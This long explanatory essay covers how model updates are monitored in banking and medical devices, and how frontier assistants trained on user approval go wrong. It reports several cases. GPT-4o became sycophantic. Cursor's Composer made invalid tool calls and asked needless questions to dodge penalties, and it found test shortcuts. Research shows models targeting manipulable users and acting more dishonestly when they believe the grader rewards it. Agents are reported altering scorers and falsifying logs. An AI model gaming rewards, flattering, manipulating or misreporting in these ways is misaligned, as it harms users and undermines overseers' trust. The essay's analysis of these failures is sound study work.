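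In Canada, OSFI gives more detail in Guideline E-23. Banks should define what counts as a breach, plan for a model that deteriorates or fails, and decide who must be told. They should also record each model's version and the date it went into use. If a bank updated this record every night, it could trace a rise in losses to a particular version. OSFI lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons to retire a model. It doesn't mention a sudden fall in overrides, which may mean that analysts have stopped checking.

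### What the FDA asks of device makers

The FDA expects a company with a predetermined change control plan to monitor its device's safety and effectiveness as it releases updates, and to describe that monitoring in the plan. The agency's example questions cover adverse events (harm that may be connected with the device) for each version, performance in subgroups of patients, missed diagnoses, and the criteria for returning to an earlier version (rollback). The company chooses its own methods and numbers.

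Counting adverse events by version matters because a yearly total can hide one bad month. Hospitals can report the version only if they know which one they had. Unique device identifiers help where labels must carry them, because each new version needs a new identifier. Missed diagnoses are harder to count than false alarms, since a nurse can report a false alarm but may never learn that an alarm should have sounded.

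The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked what hospitals and companies measure, what prompts them to look more closely, how they respond when performance falls, and how best to use clinical outcomes and user feedback in updates. It also asked how users' behaviour affects a device's performance, but not how a device affects the outcomes that people use to judge it.

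Some replies concerned who should do this work. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that companies pointed to the quality system rules, under which they already collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. The American Hospital Association warned that smaller and rural hospitals, and those that serve mostly poor patients, may lack the staff and technology to manage complex AI systems, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Together, these replies suggest a gap, because a complaint system finds only the failures that somebody notices, and it would depend on reports from hospitals that may be unable to look for them.

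In August 2026 the FDA returned to the subject in its discussion paper on generative AI devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The device's manufacturer might periodically rerun benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the device's outputs, and watch for declining performance. According to the law firm Katten (2026), it might also need to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the device is built. Lenz notes that FDA guidance allows this kind of exchange but the agency has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it does not set policy.

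The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a health care safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI. Device makers still have no standard method for answering the FDA's questions.

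### The European rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Article 72 will also require them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime.

Because the rule refers to "biased" outputs, a provider could argue that it doesn't cover the hospital alarm. The alarm's first version predicted the risk correctly, and the loop began only because staff acted on the prediction. The broader reading makes more sense, since the rule is meant to stop a system from degrading through its own influence, but the Act doesn't specify how a provider would detect such degradation.

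### Why an accuracy chart can miss the problem

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that the usual monitoring methods assume the outcome a model predicts can be observed. Once the hospital alarm prompts treatment, 30 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 60, so the alarm seems less accurate even though it is helping patients.

Retraining can make a worse model look better. If the model's predictions come to match the outcomes, an accuracy chart shows no error, even when more patients deteriorate than under the first version.

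*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to correct for this. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. The model gives a separate risk for each choice, and the monitor has to evaluate both predictions even though only one choice is made for each patient.

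Their methods build on the CUSUM chart, which adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to be chance. For the hospital alarm, the chart could track this sum over flagged patients:

S = Σ (c − yᵢ/pᵢ)

c is the share of flagged patients expected to deteriorate if untreated, say 60%. For each patient i, yᵢ is 1 if they went untreated and deteriorated, and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance they had of going untreated. Because nobody knows when a decline began, the chart uses the starting date that gives the largest sum up to today. It signals a problem when that sum passes a limit.

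Dividing by pᵢ weights the untreated patients so that they represent all patients. If 20 of 100 flagged patients go untreated by chance and 12 of them deteriorate, each of the 12 counts as five. The sum is 60 − 60 = 0, so the chart correctly shows no problem. An ordinary chart would count those 12 once each, plus the 24 treated patients who deteriorated, and show a large shortfall, with 36 cases instead of 60.

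If the hospital assigns treatment at random, it knows pᵢ. Otherwise it has to observe clinicians' treatment choices for a period and estimate pᵢ from them before monitoring can start. To do this, it must assume that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment, which is less likely to be true when the model is accurate, because clinicians then tend to follow it. It must also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, which nobody can fully check.

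Feng and colleagues also tested a chart that checks whether the model's predictions are too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no weights or preliminary period, though the second assumption still applies if treatment isn't random. They compared the methods in 12 simulated scenarios in which the risk suddenly rose for some or all patients. They set the limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

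The uncorrected chart detected the change fastest when the risk rose for everyone, partly because its accuracy figure had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Of the corrected methods, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the risk rose for patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the risk rose for patients without one, because randomising moved patients out of that larger group.

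Feng and colleagues think it reasonable to monitor this model with the check for extreme predictions, using ordinary records without randomisation. Skipping randomisation would be much easier for hospitals, but the simulated records contained all the reasons for clinicians' choices, and real records often leave some out. The check can also react to a small group for whom the model was never accurate, so a signal warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the latest update did harm. Feng and colleagues designed the charts for models that may change from one patient to the next, but they leave simulations of updating to later work.

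### Other evidence a hospital can collect

A hospital can keep running an earlier version of its alarm model on the same patients without showing its alarms to anyone. If the earlier version flags 100 patients whom the retrained one does not, and 60 of them deteriorate, the earlier version was right about those 60. This comparison requires live data in a format the earlier version can still process, and outcomes for the patients on whom the two versions disagree.

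The comparison is biased against the version in use. If the new version flags 100 other patients who also have a 60% risk, staff treat them and only 30 deteriorate. The new version's extra alarms then look half as accurate as the old version's hidden ones, even though both were equally good. The old version will also become outdated as patients and treatments change, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

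A hospital can also avoid relying on clicks by having experts audit a sample of patients' records against a reference standard. The sample has to include patients the alarm didn't flag, since any missed emergencies are among them, and auditing these patients is expensive. If 4 of 1,900 unflagged patients had emergencies, a random audit of 100 would have about a one in five chance of finding any of them. Experts can audit a larger share of patients who died, went to intensive care or scored just below the threshold, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

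An audit is much better evidence about an alarm that detects emergencies than about one that predicts them. Experts can establish whether a patient was already unstable when the alarm sounded, but not whether a patient who was treated early would have become unstable without treatment.

Delayed outcomes, such as survival after 90 days or a cardholder's dispute, are also independent of what users clicked. They suit the fraud model well, because the bank's response doesn't alter them. For the hospital alarm, they still reflect the effect of treatment, and they arrive after the model version that influenced them has been replaced.

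Override and agreement rates are available every day at almost no cost, but they are the hardest to interpret. Clinicians may confirm more alarms because the model has improved or because they have stopped examining the patient. Schabacker, in Health Data Management, similarly questions how much protection a nominal human review of X-rays provides. A hospital can find out why agreement rose by auditing some of the confirmed alarms. If clinicians began to confirm half of all alarms without examining the patient, as in the earlier example, an audit of 100 confirmations would clearly show the rise in false ones, while the agreement rate alone would suggest that the model had improved.

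### Withholding a useful alarm

Switching off the alarm for a few randomly chosen flagged patients is still the most reliable way to learn what happens without it. This can take fewer patients than a trial with two equal groups. Suppose the hospital knows from several hundred cases that 30% of flagged patients deteriorate when the alarm sounds, and the true rate without it is 60%. Switching it off for about 20 patients would then give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. About six of those 20 would deteriorate because no alarm sounded.

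The argument for doing this is that a retrained alarm that wrongly falls silent causes 30 avoidable deteriorations in every 100 such patients. Six is fewer, but the six are particular people who lose a treatment so that others may benefit, and they probably never agreed to it. Doctors generally accept random assignment only when there is real doubt about which option is better for the patient.

Doubt about whether an alarm helps patients is often justified. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. For most devices, then, a hospital that randomly withholds an alarm isn't withholding a proven benefit.

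The hospital can get some of the same information with less risk to patients. It can run the alarm silently for a few months before launch and record what happens to the patients it would have flagged, which takes no alarm away from anyone. It can install an update in half its wards first, so that every patient has some version of the alarm, though this only compares the two versions and doesn't measure the risk without an alarm. Or it can randomise only patients close to the threshold, for whom the right decision is least clear. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, random assignment still favoured the treatment the model recommended, but made the other choice more common than it would otherwise have been.

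If none of these gives the developer usable training data, the hospital should accept fewer updates. It would be wrong to keep switching off an alarm known to save patients just so the developer can retrain it every month.

### How long a failure takes to show

Suppose an alarm should catch 90% of emergencies and an update has lowered this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 315 confirmed emergencies:

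n = (1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05² ≈ 315

If 2% of patients have an emergency, detecting a fault in the alarm requires data from about 16,000 patients. A hospital with 2,000 patients a month needs eight months to collect that much. If the developer updates the alarm every month, it will have released seven newer versions since the faulty one by then.

The hospital has only 40 emergencies in a month. The alarm should miss four of them on average, and the faulty version misses six. Chance alone can easily produce that difference, so the test signals a problem only at nine or more misses. The faulty version would miss that many in only about one month in seven. The test would have an 80% chance of catching a faulty version within a month only if that version detected about 73% of emergencies or fewer.

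Running the previous version in the background helps a little, because both versions assess the same patients. If 6% of emergencies are caught only by the old version and 1% only by the new one, the hospital needs about 220 emergencies instead of 315, which still takes more than five months.

Pooling data from several hospitals helps much more. Twenty hospitals of this size would have 800 emergencies a month between them and could detect the fall in about 12 days. But someone has to confirm the emergencies in the same way at every hospital, and the hospitals all have to use the same version of the model, which they can't do if each one updates its own.

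A hospital on its own can still monitor the series of versions. After eight months it could tell that the monthly updates had averaged 85%, but not which versions were at fault. That average would be a good reason to stop updating and review the procedure.

When a bank's fraud model gets worse, the delay in detecting it comes from waiting for confirmation of which payments were fraudulent, not from a shortage of payments. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of frauds the model catches takes about 760 confirmed frauds, or 380,000 payments if 0.2% are fraudulent. A large bank may process that many payments in a day.

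### Returning to an earlier version

The FDA's question about rollback criteria matters most for these slow failures. OpenAI could see within days that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was bad, but a hospital may have to decide whether to roll back an update while the evidence is still weak.

The hospital can reasonably roll back a model on weaker evidence than it would require for a release, because a mistaken release exposes patients to a worse version, while a mistaken rollback returns them to one that has already passed its tests. It might roll back after seven missed emergencies in a month instead of nine. It would then catch the 85% version in about two months out of five and roll back a sound version in about one month out of ten. Those false alarms do little harm if the previous version is nearly as good as the current one.

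Someone also needs the authority to override or suspend a device, and Schabacker urges hospitals to decide who before they introduce it. According to Health Data Management, one person may override a single alarm, another may suspend the device across a whole unit, and someone has to decide when it is safe to switch it back on. If the maker installs updates remotely, the hospital may not be able to restore the old version itself, so its contract should specify how quickly the maker must do so.

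US bank supervisors list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as remedies for a model that performs poorly. They don't list rollback to an earlier version, but a bank is free to use it. Rollback is often the quickest remedy after a fraud model has been retrained badly. It works less well against a new kind of fraud, because the earlier version is even less able to detect it.

Restoring the old weights also doesn't remove the feedback collected under the faulty version. If an alarm was silent for a month, that month's records of patients who deteriorated without a warning are valuable evidence of untreated risk. But if the model raised so many false alarms that clinicians learned to dismiss them without looking, their dismissals are poor labels. The developer should set aside everything recorded under the faulty version until someone has worked out which records to trust. Otherwise the next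 scheduled retraining may bring the fault back.

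## Frontier models trained to earn users' approval

An AI assistant's training can work exactly as designed and still reward the wrong thing. This may be a deeper problem for its developer than a faulty alarm is for a hospital, which can go back to an earlier alarm and set aside the records it collected under the faulty one. The risk matters most when developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on rewards based on users' reactions.

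### How a reward differs from a label

If analysts mark 60% of a certain kind of payment as fraudulent, a fraud model learns to score such payments at about 60%. By contrast, training on a reward makes whatever earned a better reaction more common, so a slight preference among users can become something the assistant does almost every time.

Say 20% of an assistant's answers flatter the user. Users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the others, and each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their approval. After one round, the share of flattering answers is

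0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

After ten rounds it is 61%, and after twenty it is 91%. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and developers usually restrain it with other rewards and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Biologists describe this kind of spread with the Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. In its standard form,

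change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows a trait, w is how much training favours that answer, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is positive when training favours answers with the trait more than average. The second term covers changes in how strongly the answers themselves show the trait. In the flattery example, dividing the covariance of 0.016 by the average approval of 0.52 gives the first round's rise of three percentage points.

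To test the equation, the researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers to school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity over 20 updates. They froze the layers that produce those features, which made the second term zero. The equation accurately described how the features changed, although the reward depended only on whether the answers were right. In the same way, a developer who rewards a model for getting a thumbs-up may also reinforce whatever tends to come with one, such as length or a confident tone.

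An assistant can also earn rewards without giving better answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, became sycophantic. An assistant can convince a user that a bad plan is a good one, whereas a fraud model can't talk a cardholder out of disputing a payment. An assistant can also avoid low scores by giving people less to judge, as Cursor's Composer learned to do.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trained it to imitate good answers, then had it write responses and scored them with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

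The April update combined the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of the assistant's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

For example, suppose that on a 100-point scale, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 4 points lower than a frank one, and users score it 12 points higher. Training discourages flattery as long as user approval makes up less than a quarter of the total reward. Three changes that each shift 10% of the weight to user approval would pass separate tests, but together they shift 30%, so training begins to favour flattery.

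User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Even without using thumbs ratings in training, OpenAI would still have been selecting for whatever brought people back.

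The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning.

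The company had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published guidelines for its models' behavior discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and HH's users weren't malicious.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to all users |
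| 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The new instructions were a quick partial remedy because they didn't require replacing the model. The rollback reduced the sycophancy but didn't remove it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

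Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months, and the cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. They do show that some users who are pleased with an assistant may be in serious trouble, and that a thumbs-up doesn't record this.

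### What became of the promised reforms

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, test for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards for sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also published a comparison with the 15 August version, whereas it has acknowledged that its release notes for the April update didn't give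 enough information.

The October tests included new ones for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though they found it unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

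OpenAI later piloted a test based on real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the assistant's last reply in each. Software then labelled the new replies for safety problems. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.5.

Replaying real conversations is a good way to find problems that tidy test questions miss. But each replay changes only one reply, in a conversation that an older model helped to shape, so it can't show how people would respond to the new model over several weeks. It would also fail to detect flattery unless OpenAI labelled replies for it.

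The most important promise was that testers could stop a launch. It is harder to establish whether they now can, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

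OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable for someone who uses it to write code. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, daily use is poor evidence that the assistant is good for people.

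### Cursor's live training

Cursor is an operator, a business that builds a service on a frontier model and sets how the model behaves in that service. Cursor also retrains the model. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the last two versions of its coding agent started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has released publicly.

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of programmers at work. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts Composer's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are not significantly worse.

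Updating the model quickly helps the training as well as the customers, because the feedback then comes from nearly the same version of the model as the one being trained. With older feedback, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

CursorBench is one of the tests run before release. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). That makes it a better safeguard than another measure of customer approval, because it is less likely to share the errors in customers' feedback.

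In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, edits by the retrained model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. None of the three figures measures whether the code was correct.

Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands that an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

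Cursor's Tab model is designed to withhold suggestions that a programmer would probably reject, and the programmer loses little when it does. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug gets nothing useful from a broken command.

In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never made asking more questions a disadvantage, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't explained exactly what it changed.

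### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that exploits are a bigger risk in live training, because the model can take advantage of every step from data collection to reward. But they argue that live training also makes it harder for a model to cheat successfully. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each exploit serves as a kind of bug report. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want.

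This is a good argument when users can see the problem quickly. A programmer will notice when the agent asks a third needless question. But their annoyance helps only if it affects the reward or someone at the company hears about it. When Cursor was discarding broken tool calls, a programmer's frustration with one couldn't lower the reward.

The argument is much weaker when users can't judge the result. A new version might write tidier code but leave a hidden security flaw in 8% of its edits instead of 5%. Programmers would keep more of the edits and complain less, so Cursor's measures would improve. Cursor might not learn of the problem until three months later, when someone exploits a flaw. With a new version every five hours, it would have released more than 400 of them by then.

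GPT-4o's users both support and undermine the argument. They noticed the flattery within days, and one got the assistant to say that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. But they raised the alarm by complaining in public, whereas the preferences and return visits that OpenAI had measured before the launch favoured the flattering version. Even if real users are hard to fool as a group, their feedback may still reward a model for fooling them.

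Tests in simulated tasks can check whether code works, even when users wouldn't notice a failure. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from existing programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that they passed tests. The model found shortcuts there too. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature, the description of its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools that examined the model's actions.

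So a developer can't rely on users or simulations alone. Tests can check correctness and users can judge usefulness, but Cursor had to look at how the model earned its reward in both settings.

### Users who are easiest to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

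Training can reward manipulation even when only a small group of users is susceptible to it. Suppose manipulation raises the reward by 0.5 with the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 0.2 with everyone else. A model that manipulates everybody loses an average of 0.186 per conversation, while one that manipulates only the susceptible users gains 0.01. That gain is tiny, but if users' messages reveal who is susceptible, nothing in the reward discourages the model from targeting them.

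Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent this manipulation with more safety training and by having another model filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. Because the researchers designed the simulated users, the experiments show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would with real people.

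The group at risk may be a small share of users. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users it had at the time, 0.07% was about 560,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven of them. If an update harmed all seven and slightly pleased everyone else, its average rating would go up, so the developer could find the harm only by looking for it in the users most at risk.

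### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a reward without knowing what a reward is. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, a simulated boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles because that scored points.

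A reward-seeking model may behave well. It might decide not to rig a test because the grader that scores its outputs would probably catch it. Cursor describes Composer's broken tool calls as deliberate, but the behaviour alone is equally consistent with a habit that training happened to reinforce. The difference matters because a developer can remove a bad habit by correcting the reward, whereas a reward-seeking model may look for whatever the new reward favours.

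In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a single training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and changed what each copy believed about its grader.

They did this by training the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, rather than putting the information in the instructions, which a capable model might recognise as a test. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The grader and the leadership had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else wants the same.

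In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. The gap in honesty between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks, later versions also more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

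Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. It also showed a shift towards the grader of 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to exploit tests, compared with 33 points in the ordinary version.

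The o3 result is strong evidence that one training run increased reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the assistants people use. The versions tested came from before safety training, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after similar training and did not replicate the effect. One failure to replicate on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

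The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. A trick such as skipping a difficult test works only on certain tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all of them. If a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, the same trick has only ten chances. The general strategy has 10,000 chances in both cases.

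*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help researchers test such arguments.

If more varied training has this effect, live feedback could be a risky source of rewards, because users bring very varied tasks. The o3 experiment doesn't test this directly, since its training used automated graders, and the model sometimes set aside the wishes of users as well as others. Serving users and seeking reward overlap more when users supply the reward, but the two still diverge whenever a person would approve of something that is bad for them.

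There is also evidence that one badly designed reward doesn't necessarily corrupt a model completely. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open models on coding tasks with many possible exploits. The models' habit of exploiting tasks carried over only partly to new situations. They cheated in a chess test, for example, but sometimes ignored shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers.

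### Who trains on users' reactions

OpenAI, Cursor and researchers at Meta have confirmed that they trained released models on users' reactions. A model trained with the method that Han and colleagues describe received 28% more "love" reactions from users in a live test, but the researchers ran into reward hacking and had to balance the reward for "love" reactions against others.

Consent usually depends on the type of account. In 2025 OpenAI could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but by default it did not train on data from business customers. But if someone who had opted out pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still use the whole conversation for training. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. The change did not apply to commercial customers. Cursor offered a privacy mode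 that kept a customer's code out of training, although Jackson and colleagues do not discuss consent in their account of live training.

It's unclear from these permissions how a company uses the data. The company might use it to train a model to imitate good answers, to reward the model for users' approval or, as in OpenAI's replay test, only to check a new version. Opting out keeps a person's own conversations out of training, but they still get a model shaped by other people's ratings.

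It is harder to establish how often companies train on users' reactions. Cursor has described training cycles of about five hours for Composer and, in 2025, one and a half to two hours for its Tab model. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 discusses simulated tasks but not live training, so it is unclear how much live feedback shaped that model. Cursor is also training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' combined data. OpenAI explained the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o's training only after the April update went wrong.

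The defaults also affect whose approval shapes the model. If a developer trains a model on feedback from consumers but not from business customers, a hospital or a bank may be using an assistant trained by people in very different situations. The bank's fraud analysts know that their own decisions shape their model, but staff who use the assistant may have no way to find out whose approval shaped it or when it last changed.

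## Which bank and device rules could work for frontier models

A bank can find out who labelled its fraud model's training data, what changed last night and which version its experts last reviewed. It may learn none of this about a frontier assistant it buys. One remedy would be to hold the assistant's developer to the kinds of rules that banks and device makers already follow. The argument for doing so has three premises:

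1. An update to a frontier model raises the same questions as an update to a fraud model or a hospital alarm: whether the model is fit for its use, whether the developer may change it, and whether it still works.
2. The tools that banks and device makers use to answer these questions also work for frontier models.
3. Someone has the authority and the information to apply them.

The questions behind bank and device rules also apply to frontier models, although "fit for its use" is harder to define for them. Some of the tools work for these models, while others need to be redesigned. Regulators mostly lack the authority to require them.

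### An assistant has no single intended use

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, and a bank validates a model for the job it will do. A general assistant may draft contracts, debug programs and advise people about divorce, so it's unclear what a reviewer should test.

The developer can test the most common and the riskiest uses separately, but a good version will often fail at least one test by chance. If it has a 98% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it will pass all 50 only about 36% of the time. The developer therefore has to choose a few tests that can block a release and treat the others as warnings. The developer can also rule out behaviour that would be wrong in any use, such as flattering the user or hiding failed work.

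The problem is smaller for an operator. A bank whose assistant only answers questions about mortgages can test it on those.

A model's use can also change without retraining. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The older rules handle this well. OSFI, the Canadian bank supervisor, expects banks to reassess a model's risk when its usage materially changes. Under the same rule, a developer would have had to reassess GPT-4o's risk once many users were asking it for such advice, even if no update was due.

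### Answers that nobody can mark right or wrong

A device maker can compare its product with a reference standard, but no such standard exists for advice about a quarrel or a career. Even without knowing the right answer, a developer can test whether the assistant's answer depends on something that shouldn't matter. For example, it could show the assistant the same business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it. If the assistant's verdict changes to match the user's opinion, it is flattering at least one of them.

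An assistant that praised every plan would pass this test, so the developer would also need some plans that experts agree have serious flaws. Those plans would serve as a reference standard for a small part of what the assistant does. Neither test measures how people are doing after a month of daily conversations. To measure that, the developer has to follow real users over time, much as a hospital follows its patients.

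### A model that recognises the test

A frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a fraud model scores a test payment as it would a real one. Device makers keep test cases away from developers, but doing so would not stop a frontier model from recognising a test by what it looks like.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating this summer altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their activity logs. It also cites a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that today's safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

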